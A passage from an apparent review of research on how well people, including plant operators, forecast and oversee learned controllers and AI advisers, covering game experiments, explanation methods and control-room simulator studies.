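Anderson and colleagues tested how well people forecast an agent's next action. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent must attack one of four objects on a map. The objects are tanks, forts, towns and cities, and each is either an enemy or a friend. The agent gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its friends are damaged. When it destroys something, it moves to a new map but keeps only its remaining health, so a choice that gains points now can lose points later. The agent had trained on 30,000 games.

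The 124 participants came from Oregon State University. None was a computer science student or had taken a course on AI, but 97 had played strategy games for at least ten hours. After a tutorial, everyone worked through the same 14 of the agent's decisions. For each one, they predicted which object the agent would attack, explained why, and then saw what it did.

One group saw only the agent's action and its result. Another also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the agent's input that most affected its estimates. A third group saw bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected from each target, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars. Since the explanations came after each forecast, they could only help with later ones.

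Accuracy varied widely between decisions. For four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the group without explanations forecast correctly. For the decisions that went against people's intuitions, every group scored 25% or less, no better than guessing among four targets.

At one of these decisions, 77% of participants wrongly expected the agent to attack an enemy tank, some because it had the least health and others because it threatened a friend. The agent instead attacked an enemy fort, which was worth more points. At another decision, the agent chose a target that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and everyone who had seen only the reward bars predicted incorrectly.

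Many participants seem to have used simple rules. At the sixth decision, one person correctly forecast the agent's target "because it is the lowest health of all of the enemy objects". The same rule misled people at the decision about the tank. An operator who expects the valve on the stirred tank to close whenever the tank is cold would make the same kind of mistake.

People who score below 25%, which is worse than guessing, have probably learned or assumed something false. An operator with a false belief about the controller may be more dangerous than one who knows nothing about it, because the belief gives them a reason to trust their forecast.

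Accuracy did not improve over the session, but all participants saw the decisions in the same order, so harder decisions later could have hidden some learning.

At the end, the participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. The group that saw both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither. Only eight people noticed that the agent estimated the penalties for hitting friends incorrectly, and all eight had seen the reward bars.

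The explanations did not consistently improve forecasts. At three decisions, the group with both kinds of explanation had the lowest accuracy and the group with none had the highest. Some people in the group with both tried to consider everything and found it overwhelming. That group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Written explanations did improve forecasts of an agent's next action in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, so the result may depend on the kind of explanation.

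Forecasting an agent therefore takes more than describing it correctly. A participant could correctly say that the agent pursued points, avoided harming friends and responded to its own health. To forecast an attack, the participant also had to know how much weight the agent gave each factor when the factors favored different targets.

### What people assume about an agent

More recent studies help explain where wrong forecasts come from. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied what people infer when they watch an agent learn. They showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of training. One robot cleaned a room without breaking the furniture, and the other pushed a box of medicine across a table. The researchers asked participants to rate how much each robot had learned, but not to forecast what it would do. The ratings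 rose as the robots improved and also reflected which robot was learning faster at each stage.

The observers also attributed purposes and reasoning to the robots. In earlier interviews with nine people, some thought an agent was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety. *Grounding Insight* (2026) re-examined the 816 answers from the main study and found several common errors. Observers often thought a robot was behaving randomly or learning nothing when it was trying actions to see what they led to (exploring). They also tended to treat visible success as the sign of learning, although an agent may learn most while it appears to fail.

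An operator could make similar mistakes about a plant controller. If they assume that it puts safety first, they will expect it to act cautiously even in states where its reward doesn't favor caution. And if they judge what it has learned by how steady the temperature is, a long steady period will lead them to overestimate how much it has learned.

People also assume that an agent will choose what they would choose. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), people made a series of economic decisions, such as how much risk to take or how much money to share. They then forecast what the language model GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if they came close. For every decision, the average forecast was much closer to people's choices than to the model's. Individuals' forecasts also leaned towards their own choices. People with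 more experience of such AI systems were no more accurate.

He and colleagues repeated the experiment with forecasts of other people's choices. Participants relied on their own choices about as much as before, but their forecasts were substantially more accurate. Their own choices were a better guide to other people than to the model. The same may be true of the spaceship experiment, where the human pilot flew roughly as the students tried to and the agent did not. A language model that makes economic choices is very different from a valve controller, but Schuff and colleagues suspected that people also relied on their own choices when forecasting a simple text classifier. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes a test designed to reduce this problem by replacing mud and recharging stations with coloured shapes, so that participants could not simply assume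 what a robot would avoid or seek.

People can forecast very complex programs under the right conditions. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, tested 1,250 people on 25 programs that rank social media posts. Each person saw a feed that one of the programs had ranked and then forecast which of two new posts it would put higher. The researchers had proposed that people forecast a program well only if they recognize the concept behind its ranking, it is a single concept, and they apply it the way the program does. Forecasts were most accurate for programs that met all three conditions and close to random for those that failed any of them. People predicted some programs that used large language models better than some that only counted words.

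If this holds for controllers, operators will find a controller easier to forecast when its behaviour fits a single idea that they already use. An operator at the stirred tank, for example, might combine the temperature and concentration readings into one idea, such as "heat still to come". That operator would have a good chance of forecasting that the valve will open at 76 degrees, and would probably find it easier than someone who tries to remember separate rules for the two readings. The study used pairs of posts rather than a process that changes over time, so this still needs to be tested on controllers.

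A clear goal also seems to make behaviour easier to forecast. Jha and colleagues asked 25 people to watch 20 steps of another person's play in a simple grid game and forecast the next five actions, then compared these forecasts with those of their own program. People did better than the program when the player was pursuing a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The program did better on some mechanical patterns, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down. Knowing the goal should help operators at the tank forecast the temperature more than it helps them forecast individual valve moves.

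As in Anderson and colleagues' game, accuracy varied widely between questions in a small test reported in *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026). Thirty people read sequences of actions by game characters that a single trained program controlled, and chose which of two personality descriptions had produced each sequence. They were right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Few questions were close to the 68% average. At least 80% of the answers were correct on half of the 30 questions, but fewer than 40% were correct on five.

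### Vehicles and an air separation plant

Tests outside games are rarer, and the ones closest to process control did not use learned controllers. In *Building Mental Models through Preview of Autopilot Behaviors* (2021), ten people watched three-minute videos of a simulated self-driving car, then predicted when it would change lanes. A new way of previewing the car's behaviour seemed to improve their forecasts, but each group had only five people. The car used model predictive control, which repeatedly calculates the best next moves from a model of the system.

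*Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave* (2024) argues that drivers recognize a general pattern in an autonomous car's behavior, such as speeding up to pass, and use it to forecast roughly what the car will do. They do not forecast its exact steering and acceleration. Operators may do the same with a controller, which is another reason to allow some tolerance in timing when marking their forecasts.

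*Shadow operator* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a test in a process plant. The researchers worked with a plant in Nanjing that separates air into oxygen, nitrogen and argon and uses model predictive control. Two novice operators supervised a controller on a training simulator. The researchers programmed the controller to make wrong decisions at certain times, and the operators had to notice and take over. In three trials, neither operator took over sooner than 114 seconds after the wrong decisions began. The controller acts every 30 seconds, so it had time for almost four moves.

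Yang and colleagues attribute the delay to the slow process, in which the effects of a wrong decision take a while to appear. An operator who knew what the controller should do next might notice a wrong move before its effects appeared. The researchers did not ask the operators for forecasts, so they could not check this. The operator who trained with a simulated instructor based on the controller took over sooner than the one who trained with an expert colleague. Each group had only one person, so the difference could easily come from the people rather than the training.

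The same paper describes a real accident at the plant. After an engineer calibrated an instrument, it read about 2.6% below the true value of a key measurement. The controller relied on this reading and made the wrong adjustments. The operators on duty did not understand its unusual actions and switched it off only when an alarm sounded. They then ran the plant by hand, slowly and inefficiently, and it passed a second, more serious safety limit. The disruption lasted six hours.

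Better forecasts would not necessarily have prevented this accident. An operator who understood the controller and looked at the same false reading might have forecast its actions correctly and seen nothing wrong. An operator who worked out the plant's true state from other instruments would have expected different actions, and the mismatch would have been a useful warning. Forecasting the controller helps only if the operator also has an independent idea of what the process is doing.

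### From students to plant operators

Games let researchers test more than a hundred people and include as many failures as they need. The errors people make in games probably occur in control rooms too, because people make similar errors with spaceships, language models and text classifiers.

The percentages are much less likely to carry over to a working plant, because 40% of landings failed in the spaceship experiment, while a plant's controller might fail very rarely. If the controller failed once in 100 runs and an operator forecast as the students did, the operator would raise about 70 false alarms for every failure caught. Real operators would soon forecast failure less often, but they would then miss more failures.

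Operators also know far more about their process than the students knew about landing a spaceship, and may have watched the controller for months. This could make their forecasts much more accurate. It could also give them stronger expectations about what a sensible controller would do, which would mislead them when the learned controller works differently. The experiments with students cannot show which effect is larger.

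A plant operator may also have information that the controller lacks, whereas the participants in Anderson and colleagues' game worked from the same map as the agent. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) describes a learned controller that acts every three minutes. Its designers left measurements such as gas and electricity consumption out of its inputs, although the system could have supplied them. An operator who doesn't know this may see gas consumption jump and wrongly expect the controller to respond directly.

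## What improves the forecasts, and does it reach new situations?

Some explanations and carefully chosen examples help people forecast an agent in situations like the ones they have studied, but there is much less evidence that they help in new situations. Researchers have tried these methods because nobody can list everything a learned controller responds to, which makes most wrong expectations hard to correct directly. Some are easier to correct. For example, an engineer could tell an operator that the controller does not measure gas consumption.

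### Four kinds of help

Suppose a trainer wants to help an operator understand why the stirred tank's controller opened the cooling valve at 76 degrees, when the tank was still below target.

The trainer could show when the controller would have acted differently, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. The operator would see the actual readings beside a copy in which the concentration of unreacted feed is at its usual level and the controller closes the valve. Because only the concentration differs, the operator can infer that it changed the controller's action.

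The trainer could also show the operator important moments. A month of tank records contains more than 8,000 decisions, nearly all of them "hold". A program can pick out the dozen most important, for example those where the controller scores its best action far above the alternatives, or where its confidence in the chosen action is highest. But the program can only pick moments that are in the records, so if the feed was never cold that month, the operator will not see how the controller handles cold feed.

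Operators can notice a pattern more easily when they see contrasting cases side by side. They might watch two half-hour trends that both pass through 76 degrees. The valve closes in the one with the usual concentration, but opens in the one with twice as much unreacted feed. The trainer could also compare the learned controller with the one it replaced.

Finally, the trainer could state the rewards and penalties the controller predicts for each action. Suppose the controller is penalized for straying from 80 degrees and for using coolant. A display might show −3 for temperature and −1 for coolant if the valve opens, and −12 and 0 if it closes. The operator would see that the controller opens the valve to avoid a large temperature error later.

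### Better forecasts of similar situations

Statements about expected danger clearly helped in a small experiment. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) asked 81 online participants to forecast whether an agent would go up or down to reach a green square on each of three maps. Some coloured shapes were dangerous to the agent, but participants did not know which. On the first map, the software chose the dangerous shape after each participant guessed, so that every forecast would be wrong. That shape stayed dangerous on the other two maps.

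After each forecast, everyone saw the agent's actual choice. One group also read a sentence such as "going up feels safer" and was told which shapes were dangerous. In that group, 18 of 21 people (86%) got both later forecasts right, compared with 11 of 20 (55%) in the group that saw only the correct answer. Guessing would give 25%. Two more groups saw the agent's expected rewards, and both forecasts were right for 63% of people shown a coloured map and 67% of those shown average numbers. The difference between these groups and the group that read about the danger was not statistically significant.

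Participants did apply what they had learned to the new layouts in the later maps. But the sentence had more or less given them the rule, and the rule never changed again. They did not have to cope with a habit that stopped working, as an operator might after months of routine running.

Written explanations also improved forecasts in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, where 29 university students forecast an agent's next move on a simulated search and rescue mission before and after reading one. The best explanations came from a language model given a short list of the rules behind the agent's current action. With these, the odds of a correct forecast (correct answers per wrong one) were about 4 times as high as with no explanation. The researchers found no significant difference between these explanations and those written by a human expert.

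The odds of a correct forecast were 14 times as high with the best explanations as with those the language model wrote from a record of the agent's past moves, which suggests that the latter were worse than no explanation. Yet students liked the two kinds about equally, and they could not reliably spot false statements in what they read. Operators' opinions of an explanation are therefore a poor guide to whether it will improve their forecasts.

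An explanation of one move may also do little to help predict the next. When a language model made the forecasts, the best explanations usually led to 80 to 90% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 40% in one set of cases where the agent was about to complete its current goal, because the explanation covered only the rules for reaching that goal. Similarly, an operator who knows why the valve opened may not know when it will close again.

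### What counterfactual explanations improve

The evidence for counterfactual explanations is mixed. People's forecasts were about five percentage points more accurate with RACCER's explanations than with those from GANterfactual-RL, an older method that Huber and colleagues designed for images. Gajcin and Dusparic found that the agent would have made the move given in the explanation in only 58% of the older method's altered game states, compared with all of RACCER's. The five-point advantage may therefore reflect errors in the older explanations rather than how much good ones help.

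Unlike the RACCER study, the one by Huber and colleagues had a group without explanations, but its participants made no forecasts. The researchers trained three Pacman agents with different aims, such as eating blue ghosts or staying alive. Participants saw five moments of each agent's play and picked the objects that mattered most to it. The 23 people who also saw GANterfactual-RL's altered images averaged 1.65 points out of 3, against 0.8 for the 30 who saw only the original moments. However, the researchers had excluded seven people from the first group, partly for not looking at the explanations, and none from the second. Removing less attentive people from only one group could account for some of this large difference.

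Like RACCER's explanations, GANterfactual-RL's did not help people choose the right agent for a job. Huber and colleagues suggest that people also need to know the game well enough to judge which strategy suits the goal. Participants were no more satisfied with GANterfactual-RL's explanations than with no explanations.

In Amitai and colleagues' highway experiments, combining two kinds of help worked better than either alone, although these experiments also tested knowledge of the agent's aims rather than forecasts. Among 115 participants, those who saw both the expected rewards and a video of what would have followed a different action answered 64% of questions correctly. Those who saw only the rewards answered 45% correctly, those who saw only the videos 42%, and those who saw neither 31%. A second experiment with 49 people gave similar results for the three kinds of help, but 53% of them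 ranked the combination last. When the researchers replaced important moments with typical ones, either explanation alone did not always beat guessing. A trainer who explains an ordinary "hold" at the tank may likewise teach the operator very little.

### From one room to another

Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tested transfer to new situations most directly. Their agent moved through four connected rooms towards a goal. It usually succeeded when it started in the room used for training, but often failed when it started elsewhere. Online participants watched ten videos from the training setup and then answered ten questions about the agent.

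The researchers compared three ways of choosing the videos. One group saw random runs, and another saw runs that included the moments when the agent was most certain of its action. A third group saw runs in which a separate program steered the agent to varied places and then returned control to it. An engineer could do the same with a simulation of the tank by pushing it into an unusual state and then switching on the learned controller.

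In one task, participants saw the agent in a new room and picked its real behaviour from three videos. One wrong video showed an agent that succeeded, and the other showed a different kind of failure. In a separate task, people forecast whether the agent would succeed from starting points in all four rooms.

| Examples | Recognized the agent's behaviour | Forecast success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
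| Random runs | 4% | 63% |
| Moments of greatest certainty | 15% | 64% |
| Runs from varied places | 36% | 69% |

People who had seen the first two kinds of example did far worse on the recognition task than the 33% expected from guessing. They had mostly watched the agent succeed, and many probably picked the video in which it succeeded again. Frost and colleagues noticed that participants often assumed an agent that does well in one situation would do well everywhere.

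People who saw the runs from varied places did significantly better than the other two groups, but only about as well as guessing. Each group had just 10 people. More importantly, only these runs had shown the agent in the room used for the test. Those who recognized its behaviour there may have remembered seeing it, so the improvement is little evidence that they understood the agent.

The forecasts of success, from 57 people, did not differ significantly between the groups. Each of the two agents in this task could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, someone who always forecast failure would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any of the groups.

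Better coverage has limits too. Frost and colleagues do not expect their method to help when the response to the controller's actions has changed in every situation. Deposits on the tank's cooling jacket would cause such a change, because every valve movement would remove less heat. Examples from a simulator with a clean jacket would then show the wrong temperatures from the first move onwards.

### Learning from contrasts

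Variation theory, which researchers first tested in classrooms, is another basis for choosing examples. According to the theory, people learn the limits of a concept by seeing cases that fall outside it but are otherwise the same. A person who has seen only correct examples cannot tell which of their features matter.

*Varying How We Teach* (Horter, Glassman and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to a robot arm that moved oddly, turning its wrist joint first and working back towards the shoulder. An ordinary motion-planning program, not a learned controller, moved the arm. For each of six movements, 58 online participants tried to pick the robot's motion from three videos. The other two videos showed a natural, human-like motion and a motion that started from the shoulder.

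People who had no teaching were right 2% of the time, because about 90% of their answers were the natural motion. They seemed to expect the robot to move as a person would, much as people expected a language model to make the same economic choices they would. People who watched 14 correct examples were right 52% of the time. Another group saw 7 correct examples, each beside the shoulder-first motion for the same movement, and was right 70% of the time. The difference between the two taught groups was not statistically significant.

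The contrasts seemed to help most with new movements. When the arm started or ended in a position people had not seen, accuracy was 72% with contrasts and 50% without, a statistically significant difference. For familiar positions, accuracy was 66% with contrasts and 57% without. However, the statistical test for new positions appears to count each person twice, once for new starting points and once for new end points, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

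The result also has a simpler possible explanation. The people who learned from contrasts had already seen the shoulder-first motion labelled as wrong, and it was one of the wrong answers in every question. The other taught group first saw it in the test. Contrasts may have taught people what makes wrist-first motion distinctive, or just which video to rule out. A test with a new kind of wrong motion would help distinguish between these explanations.

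In a follow-up with a robot arm and a simulated highway, Horter, Booth and Gadiraju (*Helping People Predict Agent Behaviors by Operationalizing the Variation Theory of Learning*, 2024) also found some evidence that the approach helps people identify an agent's behaviour in new settings. They describe this as an intermediate step towards forecasting.

### Copying a similar case or working from the goal

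People can forecast an agent's action in a new state by recalling the most similar example and expecting the same action, or by inferring what the agent is trying to achieve and working out what it should do. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) wrote programs that chose examples to suit one approach or the other. They then asked 147 people to forecast an agent's actions in states that were not among the examples.

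Some participants forecast moves in a grid maze. Others forecast how an agent would treat a simulated HIV patient by turning two drugs on or off in response to six measurements. This second task is much closer to process control. The researchers disguised the names of the disease and the drugs so that medical knowledge would not help. They found that people used different approaches in different settings, and that examples chosen to match those approaches sometimes improved their forecasts.

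In computer simulations of the two approaches, copying did better for the HIV agent and working from the goal did better in the maze. Copying needs a similar example, so it is likely to fail in an off-normal state that the examples do not cover. Working from the goal can succeed in such a state, but only if the person knows how the process will respond to each action. Lage and colleagues expected this to be hard for people in the HIV task. Experienced operators have that knowledge of their own plant, so they might gain more than online participants from learning the controller's goal.

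### Explaining a failure after the surroundings change

An explanation can also help people work out why an agent has gone wrong. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained agents to make coffee in a simulated kitchen that never changed. They then moved, blocked or removed an object, and the agents failed or worked inefficiently. Seventy online participants watched videos of this and chose what had changed from lists of objects and events. Roughly half also saw generated pictures of what the agent had expected its surroundings to look like.

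People identified the cause 65% of the time with the pictures and 27% of the time without them; guessing would give about 6%. They took no longer to answer with the pictures than without. For the tank, a similar display could show the readings at which the controller would have made the move the operator expected. If the controller was acting on a faulty sensor, as at the Nanjing air separation plant, comparing those readings with other instruments might reveal the problem.

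But participants in this experiment diagnosed failures that had already happened, with the explanation in front of them, rather than forecasting what the agent would do next. The program that drew the pictures learned from the same experience as the agent, and Singh and colleagues note that its pictures may be less reliable for states far from that experience.

The programs behind Alabdulkarim and colleagues' explanations matched the agent's actions 72% of the time when combined in a simple way, and over 90% of the time where the expected rewards or dangers were strong. They were more prone to error in states the agent had rarely visited in training, so the explanations could be least accurate in the off-normal states where an operator most needs them.

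### Understanding or resemblance

Most of the improvement in these experiments could be due to test states that resembled the examples. The strongest evidence that people learned something more general is that they coped with new map layouts and new arm positions, which they could not have done by memorizing whole scenes. But those tests kept the same danger to avoid or motion to recognize. Nobody has shown that people who learn from routine behaviour can forecast a learned agent well under a kind of fault they have never seen.

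The participants were students and people recruited online, who usually had less than an hour to learn. Plant operators might transfer more of what they learn to new situations. Until someone tests this, it is safer to include off-normal states among the examples. For the tank, that means simulating cold feed, faulty sensors and a fouled cooling jacket, and letting operators watch what the controller does in each case.

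## What have plant simulator studies found?

Plant simulators let researchers start a fault at a chosen moment and measure how people deal with it, without putting a real plant at risk. Researchers often question people during the run too, usually to measure situation awareness, which means knowing the state of a process, understanding it and projecting what comes next. When people answer questions about what comes next, they are forecasting the process rather than the controller's moves.

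### How researchers question operators during a run

The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), developed by the engineer Mica Endsley. It uses freeze probes, in which researchers pause the simulation at moments the operator can't foresee, hide the displays, and ask questions. At the stirred tank, they might ask two questions about the present, what the temperature is and whether the tank is giving off more heat than usual, and one about the future, whether the temperature will be above 80 degrees in ten minutes.

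Researchers can check the operator's answer about the temperature against the simulator's records, but they may need a process expert to judge whether the tank was giving off more heat than usual. The forecast is harder to mark because the operator can change the outcome once the simulation resumes. Researchers can find the right answer by letting the simulation run on without the operator, but only at the end of a scenario, when the operator no longer affects the process. Even then, an expert may have to decide whether a very slow rise counts as a rise.

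In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the displays stay visible and the process keeps running. Researchers ask one question at a time, about the past, present or future, and usually time the answer, because an operator who knows where to look answers sooner. This suits control rooms, where operators can check trends. But answering takes time away from the process, and a question about the concentration may lead the operator to look at a reading they had ignored.

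The Process Overview Measure is designed for people who monitor process plants. Operators say whether a quantity such as a tank level has risen, fallen or stayed the same over the last few minutes, or which of these it will do in the next few. Questions about the present need different answers, because a level cannot rise or fall at a single instant. Process experts choose changes that show on the displays, stand out from normal running and fit into about three minutes, so someone who always answers "stayed the same" should score badly. When the developers tried the measure in a realistic plant simulator, it detected differences between experimental conditions that agreed with their other results.

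Researchers at the Halden reactor project in Norway argued that questions about trends leave out much of what a control room crew has to know. They also asked crews about safety functions and about main systems such as the coolant and power supplies.

In all these methods, questions about the future normally concern the plant, so a good score doesn't show that the operator can predict the controller.

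### Four levels of automation in Idaho

*Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) tested how well people handle faults when automation does more of the work. The researchers, at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, were studying how operators and automation should work together in new nuclear plants. Because trained operators and full simulators of such plants were hard to find, they built a simpler process that other people could learn.

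The simulated plant heats water, stores it and mixes it with an invented chemical in two tanks, one for each customer. The operator has to keep four tank levels, one temperature and two concentrations in range. Under manual control, the operator sets every valve, pump and heater. At the intermediate level, the software warns that one of these values is about to leave its range and proposes a remedy, which it carries out if the operator agrees. With adaptable automation, the operator can hand over any of four sections of the plant, as long as the software also runs the sections that feed it. Under full automation, the software runs everything, but the operator watches and can switch any pump or valve to manual.

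A first experiment in 2014 used 101 psychology students, who each took part for an hour. Many lost control of the process and never regained it, which made the results hard to interpret. For the 2015 experiment, the researchers recruited 16 laboratory employees, four of whom had worked as process operators, and gave each about ten hours with the simulator. Participants had to run the process by hand for ten minutes without a safety shutdown before they could start the main experiment.

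Each person then came back for four sessions and did one 20-minute run at each level of automation in each session. A run contained two planned changes and two faults, so each person faced 32 of each. In a planned change, a customer asked for a different concentration or flow, and the operator had about a minute to prepare. Every fault required the operator to act, either because the automation failed and had to be overridden or because a pump gradually delivered less without any direct warning.

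The researchers measured how many seconds the process spent with at least one quantity out of range in the minutes around each event.

| Level of automation | Minute before a planned change | Minute of the change | Minute after the change | Minute after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 | 10.6 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Intermediate | 1.8 | 8.1 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Adaptable | 0.8 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
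| Full | 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 16.7 |

Full automation kept the process in range best around planned changes and worst after faults. After a planned change, the process was out of range for 8.0 seconds under manual control and 1.0 second under full automation. After a fault, the figures were 5.8 and 16.7 seconds. People who had to approve each remedy coped with faults nearly as well as people who did everything by hand, but gained less from automation after planned changes. Le Blanc and colleagues had hoped adaptable automation would combine good routine performance with good handling of faults, but it provided only good routine performance.

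The 11-second difference after faults probably isn't all due to poorer awareness. When a pump was under automatic control, the operator had to switch it to manual before correcting its flow. The simulator also started a fault only when all seven quantities were in range. People running the process by hand often had something out of range, so faults under manual control started at better moments than usual.

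In other ways, the experiment may have made faults easier to handle than they would be in a plant. Participants met a pump fault about every ten minutes, which gave them practice that an operator watching a reliable controller for years would not get. The average time the process spent out of range after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day of the main experiment to 8.1 seconds on the fourth.

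Participants also differed greatly. After a fault, the best averaged 2 seconds out of range and the worst averaged 35. One person had 23 safety shutdowns in 29 fault trials, probably about half of all the shutdowns that followed faults. The shutdown rate after a fault was about twice as high under full automation as under manual control (0.13 against 0.06), but with so few participants, one person could have strongly affected these rates. Le Blanc and colleagues reported no significance tests for the differences between levels of automation.

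### High awareness scores before poor takeovers

The Idaho researchers also froze the simulation three times in each run and asked people which of the seven quantities were out of range. Each quantity judged correctly earned one point. People averaged 6.83 out of 7 under manual control and between 6.94 and 6.95 at the other three levels. They scored slightly better with full automation than under manual control, although they handled faults much worse.

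Le Blanc and colleagues warned against concluding that people were more aware with automation. Automation usually kept everything in range, so "nothing is out of range" was usually the correct answer. Under full automation, the process was out of range for only 0.2 seconds in the minute before a planned change, so someone who wasn't watching could have answered correctly almost every time.

Always answering "nothing" would have worked well even under manual control. Something was out of range for an average of 5.8 to 10.6 seconds of each minute the researchers measured, or about 10 to 18% of the time. If only one quantity was out of range at a time, a person who always answered "nothing" would have averaged between 6.82 and 6.90 points. The participants' average of 6.83 is no better than that. Always forecasting "hold" at the tank scores 90% for the same reason.

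The researchers also asked participants whether any planned changes, equipment faults or shutdowns had occurred in the past three minutes. Scores were highest under manual control (5.81 out of 6) and lowest under full automation (5.73). The researchers expected this pattern, but the 0.08-point difference is tiny compared with the difference in how people handled faults. Participants who controlled the process well also tended to answer both kinds of question well. Awareness may have helped them, or a well-controlled process may have made the questions easier.

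The researchers describe probes about only the present and the past, with none that required a forecast of either the process or the automation. The software was also not a learned controller, so the experiment can't show how well people anticipate one.

However, one of its results suggests that when a learned controller works in an unfamiliar way, operators may find it hard to tell whether a swing is normal or the start of a fault. In a questionnaire after each run, people rated the process as more variable under full automation than at any other level, even though full automation kept it in range best. The researchers think this was because they had trained people to adjust pump speeds until the process was steady, whereas the software repeatedly switched pumps on and off and let the concentrations swing within the allowed range. People who watched the spaceship agent had a similar problem,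 because it landed successfully by moves they wouldn't have made.

### Learned advice at a simulated formaldehyde plant

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024), Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues studied a system that used reinforcement learning to advise operators. Their simulator represents a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. It has 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant. The participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering.

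The full experiment had 92 participants in four groups. The first group used paper procedures and unprioritized alarms. The other three had prioritized alarms, and two of them also had on-screen procedures. One of those two also received advice from the AI system. Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared the 25 people who had the advice with 23 who had the same alarms and on-screen procedures but no advice.

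The advice came from two programs. The first, a model the researchers had built mainly from the plant's physical equations, identified likely faults, projected the next ten minutes in one-minute steps and recommended actions. When an action required a setting, the model gave a range, and the second program, trained by reinforcement learning, suggested a value. In one case, the model recommended a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres per hour, and the learned program suggested 5.6. If the learned program's value fell outside the range, the operator saw only the range.

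Each person faced three faults in separate runs of 15 to 18 minutes:

- **Pressure control failure:** The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and the operator had to set the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand.
- **Nitrogen supply failure:** The main nitrogen supply failed. The operator had to switch to a backup that started slowly, and reduce the pump power so that the tank pressure fell more slowly in the meantime.
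- **Cooling failure:** A cooling fault needed a repair out in the plant. The operator had to keep the reactor from overheating until a colleague could fix it, while dealing with a flood of alarms.

People with advice acted much sooner in the two nitrogen scenarios. When the pressure control failed, they switched the nitrogen valve to manual after an average of 107 seconds, compared with 276 seconds for people without advice. When the nitrogen supply failed, the averages were 63 and 267 seconds. People with advice also did significantly better on an overall measure based mainly on how quickly they cleared the low-pressure alarm.

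The advice did not clearly help with the cooling failure. People with advice switched the cooling to manual after 117 seconds on average, compared with 190 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. There was no difference in overall performance. Response times averaged 680 seconds with advice and 788 without, which also wasn't a significant difference. It isn't clear that the shorter response time was better, because a later paper on the experiment describes this measure as how long operators kept the reactor under control.

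The experiment also cannot show how much the learned program contributed. The engineers' model detected the faults and chose the actions, and it could warn people before an alarm sounded. This earlier warning might explain much of the faster response. A comparison group that received the model's advice without the learned program's values would have helped separate the two effects.

### Less frustration, and less awareness

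Mietkiewicz and colleagues concluded that the advice reduced workload, but the evidence is limited. People filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Those with advice reported significantly less frustration, but the groups did not differ significantly on the other five items or on the overall score.

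To measure situation awareness, the researchers asked SPAM questions during the runs and gave people a questionnaire afterwards. The questionnaire showed no significant difference. On the SPAM questions, people with advice scored significantly lower overall and on monitoring and intervention. They also scored lower on planning, but not significantly. Planning seems to correspond to the question about foreseeing future states, which is the closest to a forecast, so the loss was clearer for monitoring and intervention than for forecasting.

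The researchers suggest that people relied too much on the AI advice, while those who worked through the procedures took longer but understood the situation better. This is plausible, but the two groups were also questioned at different points. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Experiment data* that most participants got their questions at set times, especially after 6, 8 and 12 minutes, while people with AI advice got theirs right after particular actions. The timing alone could have lowered the scores of people with AI advice, because someone who has just changed a valve setting may be concentrating on that one part of the plant. It could also have raised their scores if the action had just made them check the relevant readings.

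In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) examined the same two groups more closely. They wrote in their abstract that the system increased situational awareness, but the group with advice again had lower SPAM scores. Eye tracking showed that people with advice looked more at the suggestions and less at the procedures. They also opened fewer of the screens that show individual sections of the plant. Someone working this way could do the right thing quickly without building the running picture of the process that Bainbridge considered so important.

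People with advice were faster, but the outcomes for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. Outcomes ranged from a safe state to a shutdown or an overheated reactor. In the alarm flood, people with advice followed the prescribed settings less accurately than in the easier scenarios and found the work more demanding. The learned program's suggested cooling temperature kept rising and falling, so following it exactly would have taken constant adjustments by hand. Abbas and colleagues suggest that in such cases it might be better to let either the program control the process directly or the operator handle it without trying to follow every suggestion.

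Among the people who had advice, those whose settings stayed closer to the learned program's suggestions tended to recover faster and to have higher SPAM scores, which complicates the idea that following advice reduces awareness. This is only a correlation, and the most attentive people may have been better both at following the advice and at answering questions. Abbas and colleagues do not mention the link with awareness among the results that remained significant after they corrected for the large number of comparisons.

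Among six people studied more closely, those more familiar with the industry tended to prefer the written procedures to the AI's suggestions. One person mostly ignored the advice and failed but still gave it a high trust rating, perhaps because they thought following it would have helped. Experienced plant operators might therefore use such advice less than students do, but six people are too few to tell.

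### Later analyses of the same experiment

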